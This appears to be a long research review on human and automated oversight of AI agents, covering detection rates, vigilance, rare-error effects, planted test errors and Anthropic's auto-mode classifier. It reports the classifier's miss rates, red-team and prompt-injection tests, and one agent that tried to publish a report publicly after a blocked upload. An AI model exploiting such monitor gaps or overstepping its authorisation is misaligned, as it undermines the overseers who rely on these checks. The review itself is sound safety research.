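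If participants catch the same number of errors in less time, checking becomes more efficient. But the study was so small that the time saving might be due to chance. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure of a wrong answer have less reason to look again or ask someone else. The researchers did not test whether this confidence led to worse decisions.

The new display may have encouraged false confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement marked as complete in the agent's trace, even if the trace was wrong. The ticks only made the agent's own account easier to see, so someone who relied on them was still trusting the agent, even though they appeared to be checking it.

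Participants also tended to check whatever had a clear answer. Nine of the 12 checked calculations, and several compared screenshots with the text, while missing errors elsewhere. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Checking a sum is quick, but finding out whether the agent overlooked a better source could take longer than doing the whole task by hand.

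The setting probably made people more careful than usual. They had nothing else to do, and they had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely. Many redid the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life.

### Preventing errors and catching them

An overseer can also reduce errors by changing how the agent works, for instance by agreeing on a plan first. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies with 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how people divided the work with the agent and how closely they were involved.

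The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people faced more reliably than it affected how well they corrected the ones they saw. Agents made fewer problematic moves under plan-based strategies, but people did not improve as much at stopping the rest. In the p × d × L rule, planning lowered p more clearly than it raised d. People's interventions also depended on whether they could tell, while the agent was working, when their judgement was needed.

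A lower p helps even if people don't catch a larger share of errors. If planning cuts harmful actions from 10 to 5, and people stop half of them either way, the number that get through falls from 5 to 2.5. But the plan itself may be wrong, and the overseer then has to notice that.

### Trusting flawed plans

An agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan and again when it turns the plan into actions. Passi and Singh call this the goal-plan-execution gap in their 2026 report for Data & Society. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people could help at each stage.

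In one study, 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or setting an alarm. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct each action before it ran, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models in current agents, so its error rates are out of date, but how people judged its plans is still informative.

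Participants in a study by He et al. judged an agent's plans poorly. Those who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87 percent of the correct ones and about the same share of the flawed ones. The researchers think the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required.

Participants who could edit the plans did not do consistently better. One flawed plan put two currency transactions into a single step, although the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Nobody got the right result without editing that plan, and only between 10 and 13 percent did with editing. On the three correct plans, edits lowered the average quality. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from about 92 percent to about 79 percent when people could edit the plan.

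Letting people correct the assistant's actions helped most when the task was a trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 5 percent of people who had to accept its choice ended up with a correct result, compared with about 23 percent of those who could override it. More than three-quarters of this second group still ended up with a wrong result.

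Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results. Both made the work more demanding, which increased c.

### What counts as missing an error

The finding about trust depends on how He and colleagues defined a flawed plan. They asked participants whether the plan could produce a correct outcome, but scored the answers by the quality of the plan. The flawed plan for the credit card bill produced the right result 78 percent of the time when nobody intervened, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome but were scored as wrong. People who trusted the trip plan scored well because the plan was correct, even though it led to the right result only 6 percent of the time.

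The web tasks had a similar problem. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and called this "probably good enough." Under a strict standard, the participant let an error through, but they didn't think it was worth correcting, and sending the agent back for one more recipe might have wasted their time.

*Looks Fine to Me* avoids most of this difficulty because each function had written requirements that its code either met or didn't. Many real tasks have no such requirements. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study with tutors who oversaw an AI assistant's chats, points out that nobody can measure how well overseers detect errors without a fixed standard for what counts as an error. Where the judgement depends on values, someone has to choose that standard.

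### Better checks or more checks

Participants in the programming experiment would have gained little by checking more often. They skipped extra checks in only six of the silent-defect tasks. If they had made extra checks in those six and done as well as in the others, they would have fixed two or three more defects.

The kind of check made a much bigger difference. Participants fixed 26 of 40 defects (65 percent) when they aimed a check at a relevant risk, but 2 of 25 (8 percent) when they made only other kinds of extra check. Some of this gap must come from skill, because a programmer who understands the task can more easily see what might go wrong. Some defects were also easier to think of than others. Telling everyone to aim their checks at relevant risks would therefore not raise the success rate to 65 percent.

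But the gap is so wide that a targeted check could be the better choice even if it takes much longer. Suppose a generic check takes one minute and a targeted one takes five. At the rates in the experiment, the generic check is worth making only if the expected loss from a defect, p × L, is more than 12.5 minutes of work, while the targeted check is worth making if the loss is more than 7.7 minutes.

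Whether even the better check is worth making depends on the stakes. In the experiment, one task in three had a silent defect, so a five-minute targeted check would save time on average if a missed defect wasted more than 23 minutes. If only one task in 50 had a defect, a missed defect would have to waste more than about six and a half hours. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and didn't call for more effort, which was reasonable because nobody would ever use the code. But a developer whose mistake would overcharge every customer who asked for a refund has good reason to spend five minutes testing a refund.

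## Why does checking fade after a run of successes?

A developer might test how an agent's code handles refunds, find no errors, and then find none in the next 50 tasks either. Eventually the five-minute test starts to feel like a waste of time. The developer may have learned that the agent is good at this, since each clean result is some evidence that errors are rare. But checking can also fade because people give early results too much weight, lose concentration, or search poorly for things they rarely find.

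### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent has the same chance of error, p, on every action. An overseer who never misses an error has checked n actions and found none. To see how bad the agent could still be, statisticians look for the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

After n actions without an error, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is close to 3/n when n is large. After 50 error-free actions, the bound is still 5.8 percent, or about one error in 17 actions. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 error-free actions.

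Real overseers also miss errors, and they count the ones they miss as successes. An agent with an error rate of p then looks like one with an error rate of p × d, so the bound has to be divided by the detection rate:

| Actions checked without finding an error | Bound if d = 1 | Bound if d = 0.5 | Bound if d = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 11.6% | 43% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

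The last column uses the detection rate of Anthropic's testers. After 50 uneventful prompts, someone who catches that few errors can't rule out that two in five of the agent's requests are bad. If the overseer would never recognise a certain kind of silent defect, d is zero for that defect, and no number of clean checks can put an upper limit on how common it is.

The bound is more cautious than a best guess. Suppose an overseer catches half of all errors and starts out thinking that every error rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. After 50 clean checks, the overseer's best estimate of the error rate is about 4 percent. If a check costs one dollar and an error costs 20, checking breaks even at an error rate of 10 percent, so it's reasonable to stop. If an error costs 2,000 dollars, the break-even rate is 0.1 percent, and the overseer should continue through about 2,000 clean checks.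 Most people know something about an agent before they start, so they could often stop sooner.

A sensible overseer would therefore check somewhat less after a run of successes, but would cut back more slowly when errors could do more harm. People who rely on small samples of experience, as players in the checking games seemed to, will stop checking too soon when an error could do serious harm. A clean record also applies only to similar work. Fifty good bug fixes are weak evidence of how an agent will handle a database or how its next version will behave.

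Checking less can also make an agent's record look better. Suppose an agent makes one error in every 50 actions on average. A programmer checks its first 300 actions and catches half the errors, or about three. Then the programmer gets busy, checks only 60 of the next 300 actions, and catches a fifth of the errors in those 60. The programmer will probably find none, and may conclude that the agent has improved when it hasn't changed.

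Manzey and colleagues propose a similar loop. Correct advice raises trust, and people who trust an aid put less effort into checking it. If nothing bad happens, the effort they saved encourages them to check even less. A failure interrupts the loop only if they notice it.

### Do early errors count for more?

If an agent's error rate never changes, the order of its successes and failures doesn't matter. If the rate might be changing, recent results should count for more than old ones. The earliest results shouldn't count most in either case. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an initial value or impression. Researchers can test for it by showing people the same results in different orders.

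Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, used a simulated system that identified insects and other arthropods. Participants saw 40 photographs, each with a name and with the parts of the picture that supposedly led to that name highlighted. The system named 19 correctly and 21 incorrectly. Half the participants saw all the correct answers first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. Everyone rated their trust in the system after every five photographs. Of the 111 people in the analysis, about half had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little about it.

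Among the people with training, trust depended heavily on whether they saw the correct answers or the errors first. Those who saw the correct answers first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, which rose only slightly during 19 correct answers in a row. Afterwards, only eight of these 27 people described an increase in trust, while 11 said they had distrusted the system throughout. One noticed that the system "got much better towards the end" but had already given up on it.

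Low trust was right for a system that was wrong more than half the time. But these people had seen all 21 errors come first, and the chance of that in a random order is about one in 131 billion. This was strong evidence that the system had improved or the photographs had become easier, so a careful observer would have trusted the later answers more.

The novices trusted the system in either order and overestimated its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues suggest that they couldn't recognise its errors. Someone who takes an early error for a correct answer won't think worse of the system for it, so the people who become more cautious after an agent's first mistakes may mainly be those who already know the subject.

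That experiment measured trust but not checking, and everyone had to look at every photograph. Manzey and colleagues measured both in the experiment where 88 students used a spacecraft's diagnostic aid, which failed at the start for half of them. They tracked the two measures over two hours in the groups that then received 20 correct diagnoses.

Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even then, it never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. The students who had seen the failure also opened slightly more of the necessary readings, and this gap lasted for the whole session. But neither group in this experiment opened significantly fewer of those readings as the session went on, even though trust rose in the group that had seen only successes.

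Students who had seen the aid fail early kept checking more than the others, but this may not have protected them for long. When the aid failed again after five correct diagnoses, none of them accepted its advice. When it failed after 20, they did hardly better than the others, even though they were still opening the readings. The groups were small, however.

Early errors can therefore leave a lasting impression, but it's less clear that they cause lasting over-checking. The researchers had told students to open the extra readings, and the entomology experiment didn't measure checking. There is even less evidence that early successes cause lasting under-checking. The trained participants lowered their trust once they saw errors, and the students' trust dropped sharply at the aid's first failure.

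An overseer's good impression of an agent seems to last until they notice an error. As agents fail less often, fewer people will start with a bad impression, and those with a good one will keep it longer. When people do notice an error, they may become cautious again only briefly, as they seemed to in the programming experiment.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, radar operators watched for faint, rare signals for hours at a time, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why they missed some. In a test he described in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 percent of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three, a decline in detection that researchers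 call the vigilance decrement.

Later researchers pointed out that Mackworth's result could reflect less willingness to report a signal as well as a loss of ability. They separated the two by counting false alarms as well as misses. Someone who reports fewer real signals and also raises fewer false alarms may be seeing as well as before but demanding more evidence. This shift explained much of the decline in many experiments. People often start a session expecting more signals than they get, and as they learn how rare signals are, they reasonably become less willing to report one.

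In other experiments, people did become worse at telling signals from non-signals, especially when events came quickly and they had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Some researchers think sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, while others think monotony lets the mind drift. A rest should help in either case, but it won't help someone who has correctly learned that signals are rare.

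How well this applies to overseers depends on how they work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that people in vigilance experiments look for signals that quickly disappear, whereas a radiologist's image stays in view until they move on. A programmer who watches an agent's commands scroll past for an hour is in much the same position as Mackworth's watchers, but one who reads a finished change between meetings is not. The lower refusal rate that Anthropic found after 50 prompts could partly be a vigilance decrement.

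People who watch continuously should find it harder to stay attentive when failures are rarer, because they go longer without having to respond to anything. Steady performance may have a similar effect, since people in the early flight simulations missed more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant. An automated reviewer may not have this weakness. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which tests how language models respond to rare failures, uses the vigilance decrement (the decline in human attention during long periods of monitoring) only as a source of hypotheses, because language models have no obvious equivalent.

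### Targets that hardly ever appear

People also miss things more often when those things are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in half of the displays, and 30 percent when they appeared in 1 percent of displays. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, and drivers notice fewer hazards when hazards are rare.

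The effect can be much larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players may also have known less about what the rarest items looked like, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

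Part of the effect can be reasonable. Suppose a blood cell has a feature that is three times as common in cancerous cells as in harmless ones. If half of all cells are cancerous, this one has a 75 percent chance of being cancerous. If only one in ten is, the chance is 25 percent, and someone who wants to be right as often as possible should call it harmless. That person will miss a larger share of cancerous cells when they are rare, but will raise fewer false alarms. Trying to be right as often as possible is a poor policy if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as it usually would in medicine.

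*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells, a task typical of the work people do to label data for training AI systems. When the students knew that 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1 percent of them on average. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose, as would happen if the students needed less evidence to call a cell cancerous.

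Epping and colleagues found that, with 10 percent of cells cancerous, the miss rate rose slightly as they increased the number of votes per image from one to seven. If each person is more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell, the majority of a group is even more likely to miss it. Programmers who are all used to seeing good code from an agent might fail together in the same way, at least if the team decides by majority. A team that investigates whenever anyone objects would catch more errors, but would also investigate more false alarms.

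Unclear evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the effect appears even when people search for a horizontal line among vertical ones. Some of those misses are hasty responses that people correct if they get the chance. People may also learn, after many displays without a target, to answer "absent" after inspecting less of the display. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most misses in laboratory searches to this kind of incomplete search. It also attributes more than a third of radiologists' missed cancers to a failure to look directly at the area around the cancer.

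*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that when people search a display that keeps changing, a rare target needs to make a stronger impression before they recognise it. Giving up early can't explain misses in these searches, because people never have to decide that the search is over.

### When the mind is elsewhere

Long stretches without a target are also boring. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of the displays for some people and 50 percent for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else.

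People missed more targets when their minds were wandering. Those who rarely saw the target, a T, also reported more mind wandering on displays that contained one. Once Dewis and colleagues accounted for mind wandering, how common the target was added little to their predictions of who would miss it. They still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect.

Their caution seems right, because the two groups showed no clear difference in mind wandering on displays without a T, which made up 90 percent of the rare-target group's work. The researchers also didn't control when people's minds wandered, so something else, such as low motivation, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

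Mind wandering is unlikely to be the full explanation. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two kinds of target in the same session, and one kind appeared more often than the other. They missed the rarer kind more often and took longer to respond when they found it. Boredom or mind wandering should have affected both kinds, so people must also have been less ready for the rarer one.

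An agent's small mistakes may keep its overseer alert without preparing them for a rare, serious one. For example, a programmer who regularly corrects badly named variables may stay engaged and still be unprepared for the one change in a thousand that exposes customer data.

### Looking less and looking without seeing

When an overseer stops checking early, a record of what they opened or where they looked can show what they left unexamined. But the record will make the check seem complete if they looked at the evidence without taking it in.

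Manzey and colleagues found both problems among the 88 students. Eleven accepted the aid's final wrong diagnosis, and six of them hadn't opened all the readings they needed. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five who had opened all the necessary readings couldn't report them correctly. Three said that a nitrogen flow had been normal when it was far too low. The flow would have been normal if the aid had been right, so they seem to have remembered what they expected. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and couldn't clearly explain why.

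Counting those in the same researchers' earlier experiment with the aid, 16 of 29 such mistakes came after a check that looked complete in the software's log.

The time people take isn't a reliable way to spot these empty checks. People who give up early answer quickly, but in the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people took slightly longer to decide correctly that no target was there when their minds were wandering. Requiring reviewers to spend at least a minute on each change might prevent some early quitting, but it could also lead to more daydreaming.

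### When failures become rarer still

Each of these explanations implies that people will catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as the errors become rarer. Loss of skill could have the same effect. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) revive Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more an automated system does for its operators, the less practice they get and the less prepared they are when it fails. They argue that people who use coding agents become distant from the code they have to review and find even simple problems hard to fix. A break may restore attention, but not a skill that someone has stopped practising or never learned.

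They make this argument in a position paper, and much of their evidence concerns older automation or AI systems that only produce text. Direct evidence about agents is limited. In most of the recent experiments, agents made mistakes in a third to a half of cases. Anthropic's planted commands were much rarer, but the company didn't vary their frequency. Nobody yet knows how quickly detection falls as agents improve.

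Even so, fewer errors can get through when people detect a smaller share of them. At the miss rates in the experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people checking 1,000 displays would miss 35 of 500 targets if targets appeared in half the displays, and three of ten if they appeared in 1 percent. The number missed falls by over 90 percent, even though the share missed more than quadruples.

The illegal items in the game are less comforting. If an item appears in 1 percent of bags and players miss it 8 percent of the time, it gets through eight times in 10,000 bags. If it appears in 0.15 percent of bags and players miss it 73 percent of the time, it gets through about 11 times. If rarity caused the whole drop in detection, making an item nearly seven times rarer would have let slightly more through.

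Whether people lose that much of the benefit depends partly on how well they detect errors to begin with. If an agent's error rate halves, a reviewer who used to catch 92 percent of its errors will let more through than before if their detection rate drops below 84 percent. For a reviewer who used to catch only 13.6 percent, the number of errors getting through would fall by about 42 percent even if they stopped catching any.

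## Which tools and training put checking effort where it is needed?

As an agent's errors become rarer, people tend to catch a smaller share of them, and telling people to check harder doesn't teach them what to look for. Better tools or training might. A remedy is worth adopting if it helps people catch more of the errors that matter, saves more resources than it uses, and keeps working once people are used to it. Researchers have rarely tested a single remedy on all three points, and some remedies exist only as proposals.

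### How auto mode reviews an action

Automated review relieves people of reading most permission prompts. Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example. According to the account that Anthropic gave in March 2026, it works like this:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run at once. So do actions that the user's standing rules allow, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
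2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can inspect and undo them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks the action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
4. The classifier has more than 20 rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or skipping a safety check. It also has a few exceptions, and it considers whether the user authorised the action. A vague request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting the copies that colleagues share.
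5. The classifier makes a quick pass, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the quick pass flags an action, the classifier makes a careful pass, in which it reasons about the same information before deciding.
6. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

In one case inside Anthropic, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to choose what to do next.

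Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Quick pass alone | Quick pass, then careful pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The test included only 52 unauthorised actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

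Adding the careful pass lets more dangerous actions through, but it makes auto mode usable. Suppose 20 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, the one-in-500 rate from the earlier example. The quick pass alone would stop about 19 of them and block about 850 harmless actions. Both passes would stop about 17 and block about 40 harmless ones. With the quick pass alone, wrong blocks would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 actions, and the user would have to approve prompts by hand again.

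Automated review adds a small amount of computing to each action the classifier checks, and a wrong block usually means the agent has to make one more attempt. In the experiment where auto mode blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands, Anthropic also found that the block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode with artificial examples, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs separately tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other content could take control of the agent. None of the 720 attempts on each of three Anthropic models in auto mode succeeded. But even without permission checks, only 0.09 percent of such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest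 models. At that rate, about two of the 2,160 attempts would be expected to succeed, so the evaluation can't show that auto mode added much protection.

Auto mode also does almost nothing about silent defects in the code, because edits inside the project skip the classifier and a mistake such as forgetting to subtract refunds from a bill doesn't break any of auto mode's rules.

### Comparing sessions that users chose

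The main evidence that auto mode reduces harm in ordinary use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't requested appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. A model graded harm from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company), and a score of 7 or more counted as serious. Manual sessions also did worse at every other level Anthropic tested.

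Users chose their own mode, though, and the work may have influenced their choice. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, and those who follow this advice use manual approval for riskier work, such as tasks where an agent could delete rows from a live database. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier were equally good reviewers.

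Standing rules could also explain some of the gap. In manual mode, a rule that allows any Python program lets those programs run without review, while auto mode ignores the rule and sends them to the classifier. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody read. Harm from unread commands is a good reason to prefer auto mode to manual approval as people actually use it, but it isn't evidence of how well people judge the prompts they do read.

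Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it compared, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference might be due to chance. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A fairer test would assign new users to a mode at random and look for serious harm in a random sample of all their sessions, not only the flagged ones. It could also show whether auto mode makes people more productive. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, but those users also chose the mode themselves.

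### The cases left for people

In auto mode, people should rarely have to approve anything. Manual approval returns only after at least three blocks, and at Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10 percent of sessions included even one. The agent may also ask the user directly after a block. Anthropic publishes no figures on how well people decide when manual approval returns or when the agent asks them.

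People who are asked to decide after a series of blocks might do better than with ordinary prompts, because the blocks are a warning. But they may not have been following the session, and presumably want the agent to finish. In Yan's study of a simulated assistant, automated sorting left people with mostly bad requests, and they still approved nearly half of the bad ones.

The closest evidence on whether a machine should pass hard cases to people comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker researched each sentence on the web 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable results that agreed. Several paid raters also judged each sentence by majority vote.

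| | AI fact-checker | Majority of raters |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% correct | 80.6% correct |
| The 280 sentences with AI confidence of 62% or less | 60.5% correct | 71.3% correct |

When people decided those 280 sentences, one in seven of the total, and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3 percent. People's accuracy also fell on the difficult sentences, but much less than the AI's.

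Auto mode instead returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, whether or not the classifier was unsure about them. Sending people the doubtful cases, such as actions that the quick pass flagged and the careful pass allowed, would be hardly better than choosing actions at random. In the example of 10,000 actions, about 810 would fit that description, and only about two of them, or one in 390, would be dangerous. To direct people's attention well, the classifier would need a confidence score that separated dangerous actions from harmless ones more sharply.

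### Planted threats at airports

Airport security officers almost never see a real bomb in an X-ray image. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of a few bags, usually between 1 and 4 percent. When an officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. It also records the planted threats that officers miss, and under European Union rules, officers who score too low must have more training.

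Planted targets can improve detection in the laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. Planted letters raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent in one experiment and from 68.7 to 74.4 percent in another, without a significant rise in false alarms. In most of the experiments, students learned straight after each planted trial whether they had found the letter. Planting helped even without this feedback, but the researchers recommend giving it because students who received it found more targets overall.

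The benefit was narrow. When students looked for two letters and the researchers planted only one of them, the students became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often but didn't inspect more of the display, which may explain the result. If code reviewers respond the same way, planting date-handling mistakes might help them find other date errors but not a missing password check.

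Research at airports has concentrated on whether planted threats accurately measure how well officers detect threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw at one European airport over four years. They compared the officers' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray check. Officers found 79 percent of those items. Officers who scored higher on planted images did better, with almost one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test for each additional standard deviation in score.

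Planted images are therefore a useful measure, but the study doesn't show that they improve detection, because every officer in it saw them. The letter-search paper cites a study in which airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that hadn't, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

It's also unclear how long any benefit lasts. Scores at the European airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether officers had become better at finding threats or more familiar with the planted images. Some images are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate how realistic 600 images were. About a third looked unrealistic, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe or a gun on top of a small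 purse. This was true of 65 percent of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those with a bag or suitcase.

An officer who learns to spot fakes could get a high score without getting better at finding bombs. Buser and colleagues also warn that officers who only ever see planted threats may assume a bag is safe when the system tells them that nothing in it was planted. The researchers therefore think airports should keep running covert tests with real items.

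### Planted errors for people who oversee agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output. If an overseer misses one, the organisation could offer them a break, a different task or more training. The idea hasn't been tested by Mitchell and colleagues. Permission prompts would be easy to start with, because a tool can show a dangerous command without running it, as Anthropic's tool did in the company's experiment. Planting a defect in finished code is riskier, since someone has to make sure it is removed.

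Planting many errors could cost more than it saves. In the letter-search experiments that produced the gains above, students saw one planted target for every three real displays. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 real actions, two of which contain errors that would each cost 2,000 dollars, and also checks 333 planted errors at a dollar each. If the detection rate rises by seven percentage points, the reviewer prevents another 280 dollars of losses on average but spends 333 dollars' worth of time checking planted errors, and writing them adds to the cost. At the airports' rate of about three per 100, checking planted errors would take only about 30 dollars' worth of time, but the letter-search experiments didn't test a rate that low.

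Planted errors may be more useful for measuring how much people catch. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per officer were enough for a rough comparison between officers, at least while the images remained difficult. They recommend a more reliable measure before anyone faces consequences for a low score. The most reliable level they considered required about 480 images per officer on average. At three planted errors per 100 changes, a code reviewer would need to check about 3,300 changes to see 100 planted errors, or about 13 changes every working day for a year. A team could get a useful estimate of its overall detection rate much sooner by pooling its results.

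Pooling would also reduce a problem that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, which is that measuring overseers this way is a form of workplace surveillance. A company could start using the scores to judge employees, who might then focus on raising their scores.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they see or accept a machine's answer, for example by writing down their own decision first. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and co-authors as evidence that this can reduce over-reliance on AI advice.

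People may not keep using such a method. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance, and many users of Claude Code turned permission prompts off. Deciding first also takes time. It may be quick to judge whether a sentence is true, but a programmer who had to work out an answer before reading an agent's code would do much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

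A reviewer could instead write down one way the code might be wrong before looking at the test results. This form of cognitive forcing takes less effort. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests it could help, because most of the missed defects followed checks that weren't aimed at a relevant risk, but the experiment didn't test this remedy.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recounts visual search research on the low-prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss targets more often when targets are rare. The effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. But it returned when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target. Similarly, a reviewer who has to name the most suspicious line of code may pick the right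 line and still decide that it's fine.

### Showing evidence without the verdict

A tool can also leave some of the thinking to the user by giving only part of its answer. Jain and colleagues tested this on the sentences where their AI fact-checker had low confidence. One group of raters worked without help, and nine others each saw a different selection of the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

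Raters without help were right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for those who saw search results and selected quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. This was the only kind of help that made a statistically reliable difference overall. It raised accuracy by eight percentage points when the AI's hidden verdict was correct and did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong.

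Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, with about 86 percent accuracy. But they did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Showing raters one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate didn't help either.

In a further round, several raters judged each doubtful sentence with the help of the evidence, and the majority decided. Overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone, a gain of about 70 correct answers. The raters judged 280 sentences, with about five or six ratings for each. At 15 ratings an hour, that comes to roughly 100 hours, or about an hour and a half of human work for each additional correct answer. That much work could be justified for answers in a medical guide, but not for answers to trivia questions.

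When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, evidence no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and seeing the AI's full answer with its confidence now made raters less accurate than having no help. Accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, although weaker raters may also have left the pool.

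Overseeing an agent is harder than fact-checking, because the relevant evidence is scattered through a long record of actions. Organising that record doesn't always help people judge it correctly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed an agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt surer of their answers, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Monitors that point to important choices

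Another approach is to have a second AI system read the record and pick out the choices that a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight AI models in this role on 300 software examples of three kinds:

- In 100 examples, the researchers deleted several requirements from a program's documentation. The monitor had to find important behaviour that the remaining text didn't specify.
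- In another 100, they changed five things that a program did, so that it no longer matched its documentation but still passed its existing tests. These were silent defects.
- The last 100 came from real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. The monitor read the record up to that point and had to identify the choice that led to the objection.

The researchers also wrote a program that sorts the evidence into linked activities before the monitor reads it. On the real sessions, monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases with the unsorted record, depending on the model, and in 37% to 61% with the sorted record.

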